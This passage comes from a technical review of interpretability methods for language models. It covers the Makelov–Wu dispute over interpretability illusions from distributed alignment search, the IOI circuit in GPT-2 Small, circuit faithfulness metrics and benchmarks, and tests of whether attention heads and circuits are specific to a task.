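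Llama-3.2-1B, added later under the same rules, passed when Eftekharizadeh swapped the direction's value. The scrambled directions had only 16% to 23% of the cue direction's effect, but in the audit their edits were also only 36% to 39% as large. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, the scrambled directions had about 40% to 65% as much effect per unit of edit, a range that includes the threshold of one half. Some difference in edit size is hard to avoid, because a swap changes the value along a direction by as much as the cue does, and a direction fitted to the cue captures more of that change. The model may also have passed because switching the cue to X′ makes the cue disagree with the answer that the model has to explain.

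The same model shows why the frozen test set is useful. Erasing the model's cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection set, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test set, the effect was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that use of the cue is "not established". This caution is apt because the expert's sentence stayed in the prompt during the explanation. The model could still get the cue from those words at later positions, whatever the edit did to a single token after them. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, always layer 2 or 3, but the model may use the cue elsewhere.

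### A direction made of two unrelated parts

An effect can depend on the donor's value and still mislead. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and illustrate it with a toy network that has hidden values (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). The first unit is inert because its output weight is 0, the second is dormant because its value is 0 for every x, and the third carries the signal.

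Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The readings along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so they differ by 4/√2.
2. Adding 4/√2 times v to the original values gives (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The network now gives the donor's answer, although the third unit, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. Patching the first unit alone leaves the output at 1 because the output doesn't depend on that unit. Patching the second unit alone also leaves the output at 1, because that unit is 0 in both runs. Patching along v changes the output because the inert first unit differs between the inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the dormant second unit, which affects the output. A donor control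 would not catch this, since a donor value of 7 would produce an output of 7.

Researchers are unlikely to pick such a direction by hand, but a training procedure can find one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it produces the output expected from the donor's value. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on GPT-2 Small to find the signal for whether the repeated name in an IOI sentence comes first or second. They searched in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer.

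They then split each direction into a part that later components can read and an inert part. For the residual stream, "inert" means unreadable by the three attention heads that do most of the copying of the correct name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The accuracy columns give the share of prompts on which the prediction flipped.

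| What was patched | MLP: reduction | MLP: accuracy | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Inert part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Without its inert part, the MLP direction loses most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so such a direction does not depend on what the MLP has learned. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that sit between two components communicating through the residual stream. Patching along these directions could violate one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu want authors to disclose, that patching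 does not activate a dormant pathway.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, which rejects the word "illusion". They argue that good directions also fail the test. Their example is the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues accept as the real carrier of the signal. Only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output, so the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the accepted direction looks like an illusion.

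This result depends on a detail of the calculation. The readable part is shorter than the original direction, and a patch uses the direction twice, to take the reading and to write the change. Wu and colleagues add in a footnote that rescaling the part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the discrepancy larger. Working it through shows that rescaling removes the discrepancy:

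| Direction | Output from the full patch | Readable part, not rescaled | Readable part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit (accepted) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First and second units (illusory) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the accepted direction does worse than the illusory one, and with rescaling both pass. The footnote is wrong, but the main point, that the test cannot identify the faithful direction, holds for this network. The network is an extreme case because its output is a single number, so it has only one readable direction. GPT-2 Small's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, which gives the test more to distinguish.

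Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a faithful direction will usually have an inert part, because inputs cause activations to vary in many directions, probably including some that later weights ignore. They regard this as a fact about geometry.

They also find the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, and they read this as a failure to find anything. They object that the logit measure can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a 50% reduction although the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

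Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for factual recall, where a patch could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may only return the donor's answer. This is a strong objection to the factual experiment, but it doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which tested directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

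### What remains in dispute

The two groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues' own search found an accuracy of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Neither group would say that GPT-2 Small stores name position in the MLP direction. They disagree about whether the direction's partial effect reveals something real about the network.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, and that the patch could change only one of them. They think this is unlikely because the effect persists with random weights, and it would be surprising if every MLP along the way contained such a pair. They also concede that in the toy network, rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. Their argument therefore depends on attention heads and MLPs being meaningful units whose activations an explanation should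 not mix freely.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a case where the right answer is less debatable. An English model should choose "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural, regardless of gender. Suppose we add a neuron that records gender but doesn't affect the output. Patching along a direction halfway between this neuron's direction and the one that controls verb number can make the verb depend on the gender of the subject in the donor input. The patch then appears to reveal a rule that the model doesn't follow. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS finds such "parasite features" in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when they allow it slightly more flexibility than a rotation. The direction that controls the verb is active on ordinary inputs, so a search for dormant pathways would miss the problem. However, the researchers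 acknowledge that causal independence between two directions in a network is hard to define.

*Whose Effect Is It?* proposes comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. The usual DAS training objective rewards larger effects, which favours such parts. Changing only the objective, so that it rewards matching the effect the network itself produces, removed most of the excess. The effect of Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction exceeds that of the whole activation by about 55 percentage points, compared with 17 for the residual-stream direction.

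This control fails to expose the illusory direction in the toy network, because patching all three units also gives 5. Makelov and colleagues' best evidence for their residual-stream direction came from a different check. Without using DAS, they calculated which direction most strongly shifts the attention of the heads that copy the name. Its cosine similarity with their residual-stream direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The calculated direction also separated the two name orders, and patching along it reduced the logit difference by 111.5%. Later heads therefore read nearly the same direction that separates the inputs, which is not true of the pairs of directions in the toy network or the gender example.

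## Testing whether a set of heads forms the circuit for a task

A direction that outperforms its controls is only part of an explanation. To claim a circuit, a researcher has to name the components that produce the behaviour, describe how they connect, and show that the model uses them to do the task. The best-known attempt is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) made up of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small.

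### Tracing the answer backwards

A simple procedure solves IOI: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that carry it out. Ordinary activation patching is a blunt tool for this, because changing one head's output also changes every later head that reads it. They therefore introduced *path patching*, which isolates the effect of one sender head on one receiver:

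1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI prompt again, giving the sender its output from the other prompt and holding every other head at its original output. The MLP blocks recompute as usual.
3. Save the value that the receiver takes in this run.
4. Run the IOI prompt a last time with only the receiver's saved value substituted.

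If the logit difference falls a lot, the route from sender to receiver matters for the task. Wang and colleagues started with the end of the residual stream as the receiver and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that push the output strongly towards the right name. They called these heads *name movers*. On average, name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. Their weights also copy whatever name they attend to. In a test, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

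The next receiver was the name movers' *query*, the vector that determines where a head attends when it is matched against earlier positions. Working backwards in this way identified seven classes of head. The table uses the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
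| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal by attending from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Read that signal at the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
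| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The "S" in S-Inhibition stands for the subject, John. To find out what these heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced their output with output from prompts where the repeated name was in a different position, was a different name, or both. The logit difference was roughly

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each term is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the swapped one, and the name term is 0 for a random name. With both swapped, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred John about as strongly as it had preferred Mary. This is good evidence for a use claim, since the answer follows the content of the signal.

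The circuit contains no MLP blocks, but Wang and colleagues left the model's MLP blocks running when they tested it. The model still did well when they removed any single MLP block after the first, but it could not do the task when they removed all of them together. The 26 heads therefore perform IOI only with the help of components outside the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

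To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that one name appears twice. They set three criteria, stated here with F for the average logit difference, M for the full model and C for the circuit.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform like the model, so the following gap should be small:

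|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, against a logit difference of 3.56 for the full model. The circuit therefore recovers 87% of the model's performance.

*Completeness* requires the two to stay similar when the same heads are missing from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

*Minimality* requires every head v to matter in at least one situation. For each v there should be a set K for which this difference is large:

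|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

The three-unit network with a spare copy of the label shows why faithfulness is not enough. Its output is 2·g·sign(a + b), where a and b both equal the label and g is always 1. The circuit {a, g} is faithful because setting b to zero leaves the logit difference at 2. But removing a lowers the logit difference to 0 in this circuit and leaves it at 2 in the full network, where b still carries the label. The circuit is therefore incomplete by 2. Adding b makes it complete, and b passes the minimality test because removing it when a is already missing changes the logit difference by 2.

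Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing the logit differences of the two. The circuit looked complete when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search for the sets that produced the largest gap between circuit and model found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of that logit difference.

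Lin and Liu wanted the paper to declare the assumption that the circuit includes every pathway for the task. Completeness checks this assumption directly, and the greedy search shows that it is false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit fails their hardest tests.

Wang and colleagues also compared the full circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers, among others. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit came within 0.46. A researcher who selected circuits by faithfulness alone would have chosen the simpler one and missed heads that affect the output. The simpler circuit did worse when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

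### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads with the largest positive effect on the answer, to check whether they had missed other heads that did the same job. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and one of the negative name movers reversed its role and supported the right answer.

Path patching revealed the name movers' effect because it holds the other heads at their original outputs, which stops them from compensating. A researcher who had only ablated the name movers could easily have concluded that the model hardly uses them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup heads come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

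The backup class contains eight heads. Among the heads not already in another class, these had the largest direct effect after the ablation. Only four behave much like name movers, while two copy both names equally and two mainly follow the subject. The choice of eight was somewhat arbitrary, though Wang and colleagues report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit.

### Testing what the heads pass on

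Removing heads shows which ones matter, but a circuit claim usually also describes what each one does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents a method for testing that description. The researcher works out which activations could be swapped between inputs without changing the behaviour if the description were true, then swaps them and checks whether the behaviour changes.

If S-Inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, their output from any prompt with the repeated name in the same position should work equally well. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments amounts to this test. When they kept the position but randomised the name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so the position-only description is incomplete.

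The full method treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that this growth often makes the method impractical.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues examined whether the 87% figure for the IOI circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. They compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then varied the method on the IOI circuit.

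| Change to the method | Effect on the percentage recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit, not whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from a single prompt with unrelated names, not an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts with unrelated names | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Much higher |

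Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its connections at particular token positions, so ablating connections at those positions most closely matches their claim. With this ablation, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

The order of averaging and dividing matters because some prompts have a small logit difference. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On real prompts, a few of these percentages reached tens of thousands. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

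Some of these choices depend on what the circuit is meant to explain. Zero ablation removes information that is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that the answer should be a name, while mean ablation preserves it, as with unit g in the three-unit network. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for a circuit meant to explain why the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation for one meant to explain only which name it outputs.

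The choice of ablation can also change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied small transformers compiled from known programs. In one, a connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. An earlier benchmark had included this connection in the true circuit because zeroing it breaks the program. Search methods based on patching left it out, and the benchmark counted that as an error. Once Miller and colleagues matched the definition of the true circuit to the ablation, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

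### Statistical tests

A percentage does not say how good a circuit has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced it with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
- **Independence.** After removal of the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
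- **Minimality.** Removing any one connection should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

Two circuits that researchers built by hand into small models passed all three tests. Of the four circuits found in trained models, the one for induction passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python docstrings passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit for comparing years failed all three.

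These failures count less against the circuits than they appear to. The equivalence test considers only whether the circuit or the full model scores higher on each prompt, so a circuit that recovered 99% of the model's performance on every prompt would fail. The minimality test removes one connection at a time from an otherwise intact circuit. Backup heads will tend to fail it because they do little while the name movers are working, even though the completeness test requires them. Conversely, a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no evidence against it, so passing is easier with few prompts.

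Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, a less strict test, and concluded that the discovered circuits are far from random subnetworks. The circuits could still be improved, since in two cases removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

### What the MIB benchmark measures

Most researchers now search for circuits with algorithms, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare them. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. It measures faithfulness as

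f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to an altered prompt, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated network scores 0, and one that matches the full network scores 1.

An algorithm submits circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. If k is the fraction of connections in the circuit, the benchmark calculates two scores:

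CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how much the circuit's behaviour differs from the model's, so 0 is best. Random circuits for IOI in GPT-2 Small have a CMD of 0.75, while circuits found by several algorithms have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03. The best overall approach was a form of *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection without running each patch separately.

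In 2025, teams in a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop tried to beat these results on hidden test data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams submitted eight circuit methods. One team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and did especially well on CMD. Another combined several methods and had the strongest CPR results. Arad and colleagues report no clear winner because the best method depends on the metric.

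Quite different circuits score well on the two metrics. The combined method had a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 Small, so its circuits averaged more than twice the model's own performance. A circuit can achieve this by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers. The same circuits would have a CMD of at least 1.43, but the reported CMD is 0.03, so the two scores must come from different circuits. CMD is the better metric for researchers who want to explain the model.

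An algorithm can have a good CMD and still find the wrong connections. Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known IOI circuit and measured how well each algorithm ranked the circuit's connections above the others. Patching every connection individually had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 Small, at 0.02, but its AUROC on the known circuit was only 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because it was run on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because it tests connections one at a time. Neither CPR nor CMD tests completeness, so omitting a backup pathway does not worsen an algorithm's score.

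### Choosing heads by what they attend to

It takes less work to look for heads with the attention patterns that Wang and colleagues described and then ablate them. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested whether this method finds the same circuit in other models. The study covered Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. In the IOI experiments, Xu picked the five heads that most clearly attended to the right name ("name-mover" heads) and the five that most clearly attended to the subject ("S-Inhibition" heads). Xu used fixed thresholds to select the previous-token and induction heads. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating each group.

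| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

In Pythia, ablating the heads that look like name movers raised accuracy by 7 points, while ablating the previous-token heads reduced accuracy almost to zero. Xu concludes that Pythia computes the answer before the name-mover heads run, and that their attention merely reflects it. Like a good probe result, an attention pattern therefore identifies a candidate without establishing its role.

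The claim that Pythia's name-mover heads have no causal role is too strong. Ablating the S-Inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, while ablating both groups lowered it by 53. The extra 20-point drop would not be expected if the name-mover heads did nothing. Ablating both groups also changed the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had the higher logit. This resembles the redundancy in GPT-2 Small, where removing the name movers does little harm while other heads can replace them. Xu describes the two groups together as a redundant pathway, but does not report a control that removes ten random heads.

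Accuracy can also hide an effect. Ablating OLMoE's S-Inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

Xu repeated the procedure on three more tasks: choosing a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and remembering which person lives in which city. The abstract reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same main group of heads "at comparable effect size". This is a weak test of difference, because two combinations can share a main group and still count as different if their effect sizes differ. On the city task, for example, previous-token heads had the largest harmful effect in both OLMo and OLMoE, at 32 and 38 points.

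### One random control or ten

Xu compared the chosen heads with *matched random heads*, which are the same number of other heads from the same layers. The ratio of the two effects measures how specific the effect is to the chosen heads. The first comparisons used one random draw, and Xu later repeated several of them with ten. The last column below gives the difference between the chosen heads' effect and the average effect of the ten draws, in standard deviations of those draws.

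| Heads ablated | Effect | One draw | Ratio | Ten draws (mean ± s.d.) | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, S-Inhibition | −32 | +5 | "∞" | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| OLMo, name-mover | −17 | −11 | 1.5 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| OLMoE, name-mover | −18 | −0.6 | 30 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Pythia, S-Inhibition | −33 | −6 | 5 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Pythia, sequence heads | −38 | −3.4 | 11 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
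| OLMo, sequence heads | −81 | −41 | 2 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

For OLMo's S-Inhibition heads, the single random draw raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu called the ratio infinite and the result the cleanest in the study. Over ten draws, the random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and the ratio fell to 4.8. The S-Inhibition heads still have a much larger effect than most random choices would, but the infinite ratio came from one lucky draw. Xu's later list of categories still gives the ratio as infinite.

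The ratio for Pythia's sequence heads changed even more, falling from about 11 to 1.8. Individual draws ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. Xu attributes this kind of instability to layer 0, where removing any heads can disrupt the processing of the input. This explanation fits OLMo, whose five sequence heads are all in layer 0, but Pythia's are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8.

Ratios are a poor summary when the control's effect is close to zero. OLMoE's name-mover heads have a ratio of 34, the highest finite value in the table, but the average control effect is −0.5 with a 95% interval from about −4 to +3, which is compatible with any ratio from about 4 upwards. The difference of 17.5 points, reported with the spread of the draws, is much more stable. The ten-draw results do not include the 82-point drop for Pythia's previous-token heads, the largest in the IOI experiments.

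### Five outcomes and their thresholds

Xu sorts the results into five categories.

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest effect for that model and task, and at least 3 times the control's |
| Secondary cause | Typically at least 10 points and at least 3 times the control's effect, but another group has a larger effect |
| Correlate | Little or no effect, although the heads have the expected attention pattern |
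| Interferer | Ablation improves performance, and so does ablating the heads individually |
| Null | Within about one standard deviation of the control, and at most twice its effect |

Separating these outcomes is more informative than reporting only whether a circuit was found, but Xu applies the rules inconsistently. Xu lists OLMo's name-mover heads as a secondary cause with a ratio of 1.8, although they fall below the threshold of 3 and meet both conditions for a null. The summary of results also lists the sequence heads in Pythia and OLMo as main causes, with ratios of 1.8 and 1.4, but the Pythia result is another null under the stated rules.

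The categories also overlap. A correlate and a null can both have the expected attention pattern and no effect, and a group of heads with a working backup could be classed as either. Ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads raised IOI accuracy by 26 points, but Xu classes them as null because no individual head had this effect.

Heads interfered most clearly in the city task, where a prompt has the form "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in" and the model should answer "Paris". Xu selected the five heads in Pythia that attended most to the right city. Ablating them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, while ablating matched random heads lowered it by 7.6 points. Ablating any one of the five alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points.

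Part of the gain may come from the model outputting a city more often, since its top answer was frequently some other word. But the ablation also improved the choice between the cities. Before the ablation, the right city outranked the wrong one on only 73.2% of prompts, and accuracy could not have reached 86.4% unless that share rose by at least 13 points.

Xu's explanation is that four of the five heads attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, whatever it is, and only secondarily to the city. Xu then excluded such heads and took the top five that remained, including one from the original group. Ablating these five lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same filter failed in OLMo. All five heads originally selected there attend mainly to the first token, yet three of them support the task, and ablating the five heads chosen after filtering had almost no effect.

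Xu recommends ablating every selected head individually. This would show whether a group contains both helpful and harmful heads, but it cannot detect redundancy. In GPT-2 Small, even removing all three name mover heads together barely changed the result.

### Checking the baseline

Xu reports that GPT-2 with 124 million parameters cannot do IOI. Its accuracy was 13%, and it preferred the right name to the wrong one on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small, which is the same size, preferred the right name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. Mueller and colleagues report an accuracy of 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%.

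The likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. The companion paper, Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), lists "GPT-2 124M" as a model trained with the nanoGPT code on the FineWeb dataset, not the model OpenAI released. The papers also describe different ablations, since *Spectral Probe-Circuits* sets the heads' outputs to zero and the later paper replaces them with an average. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that this difference could change the numbers.

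The mistaken baseline does not affect the measurements on the three larger models, but it left Xu without a useful positive control. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small is the one model for which researchers already had a detailed account of the IOI circuit, so it could have shown whether the procedure detects known name movers. The procedure might well have missed them, because removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, which would probably count as a correlate or a null under Xu's rules.

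## Testing whether the circuit is specific to the task

If removing certain heads makes a model fail at a task, those heads may carry out that task, or the model may need them for everything it does. A comparison with matched random heads cannot distinguish these cases, because removing heads needed for every task would also do more damage than removing random ones.

The two-task version of the three-unit network has outputs 2·a·g and 2·c·g. Zeroing a and g reduces accuracy on the first task from 100% to 50%, so the circuit {a, g} is necessary for that task. But it also reduces accuracy on the second task to chance, because both tasks need g.

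### Cross-task ablation, step by step

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, test circuits for two more properties. A circuit is *consistent* if mostly the same parts matter on different examples of the task. It is *specific* if removing it harms the task more than removing another task's circuit does. The procedure has seven steps:

1. For each example i, score every unit by its estimated effect on the answer and keep the top K% as that example's circuit, Cᵢ.
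2. Form the task's *consensus circuit*, S, from the units that appear in at least a fraction P of the example circuits.
3. Measure consistency as *reuse*, the average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ| over the examples.
4. Zero S, then separately zero a random set from outside S with the same number of units of each type. Necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model.
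5. Zero each of the other tasks' circuits in turn. If Δ(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A after the removal of task B's circuit, then the *specificity gap* for A = Δ(A, A) − the average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks.
6. Measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, |S_A ∩ S_B| / |S_A ∪ S_B|, which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.
7. Split each pair of circuits into the shared parts, the parts only in A's circuit and the parts only in B's, and zero each set separately.

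The last step matters because a circuit with no specificity gap can still contain a part that is entirely specific to one task. In the two-task network, removing either {a, g} or {c, g} lowers the first task's score by 50 points, so the specificity gap is zero. Zeroing the parts separately shows that a is used only for the first task and g is used for both.

The gap can also be misleadingly large, because it compares the effects of removing different circuits on one task and doesn't show what removing one circuit does to other tasks. Suppose that removing the addition circuit lowers the score on every task by 60 points, and that removing any other circuit doesn't affect addition. The gap for addition is then 60 points, even though its circuit isn't specific to addition. Averaged over all tasks, the gap is the same whether we hold the task or the circuit fixed, because both calculations subtract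 the same cross-task effects. For a single circuit, however, the two gaps can differ, so a researcher making a claim about one circuit should report both.

### Consistent parts are rarely specific

Li and Subramani applied the test to five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They used 1,000 examples of each task to find the circuits and 200 others to measure accuracy.

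They scored units at two levels of detail, using two methods that approximate activation patching. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a unit's activation between two prompts by a gradient averaged over several points between them. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal calculated under modified rules. At the component level, each unit is an attention head or a whole MLP block, and a model has 234 to 1,188 units. At the neuron level, each unit is one MLP neuron, and a model has 229,376 to 350,208. The table gives the main results, with K at 10% and P at 50%.

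| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) | Gap with averages instead of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Most of a component-level circuit recurs across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron-level circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across examples.

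High reuse is also poor evidence that a circuit does the task. Li and Subramani tracked reuse during the training of OLMo-2-1B, using a stricter threshold of P = 95%. Reuse peaked at 44% to 67% within the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens. The model's accuracy on four of the six tasks stayed near chance for most of training, so the recurring components cannot have been solving those tasks.

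### Why the component-level gap is so small

The EAP-IG circuits consist largely of MLP blocks. The circuit for addition contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks is unlikely to do any task well, so removing one such circuit will do about as much damage as removing another, even if each also contains a few task-specific heads. The small gap shows that these circuits are not specific to their tasks, but the models may still have parts that are.

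The same numbers also make the necessity score less reliable. Gemma's addition circuit contains 24 MLP blocks and leaves only two outside it, so a random set drawn from outside the circuit cannot contain as many. Part of the apparent necessity may therefore come from the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads. The RelP circuits in the two Gemma models leave enough MLP blocks for a matched random set, and their mean necessity is only 0.11 and 0.08. These two models also account for nearly all of RelP's specificity gap, at 13.1 and 13.7 points, while the other three have gaps between −1.0 and 1.1.

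In the two-task network, replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros would leave unit g unchanged, since g never varies, and would raise the gap from 0 to 50 points. In the real models, the same switch barely changed the component-level gap. The shared components therefore probably do work that depends on the input, such as processing its words, rather than just supplying a constant signal.

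For each task, Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in the circuit of every example, then separated those shared across tasks from those found in only one task's circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found in only one task's circuit generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the clearest exception. Without the components found only in its circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

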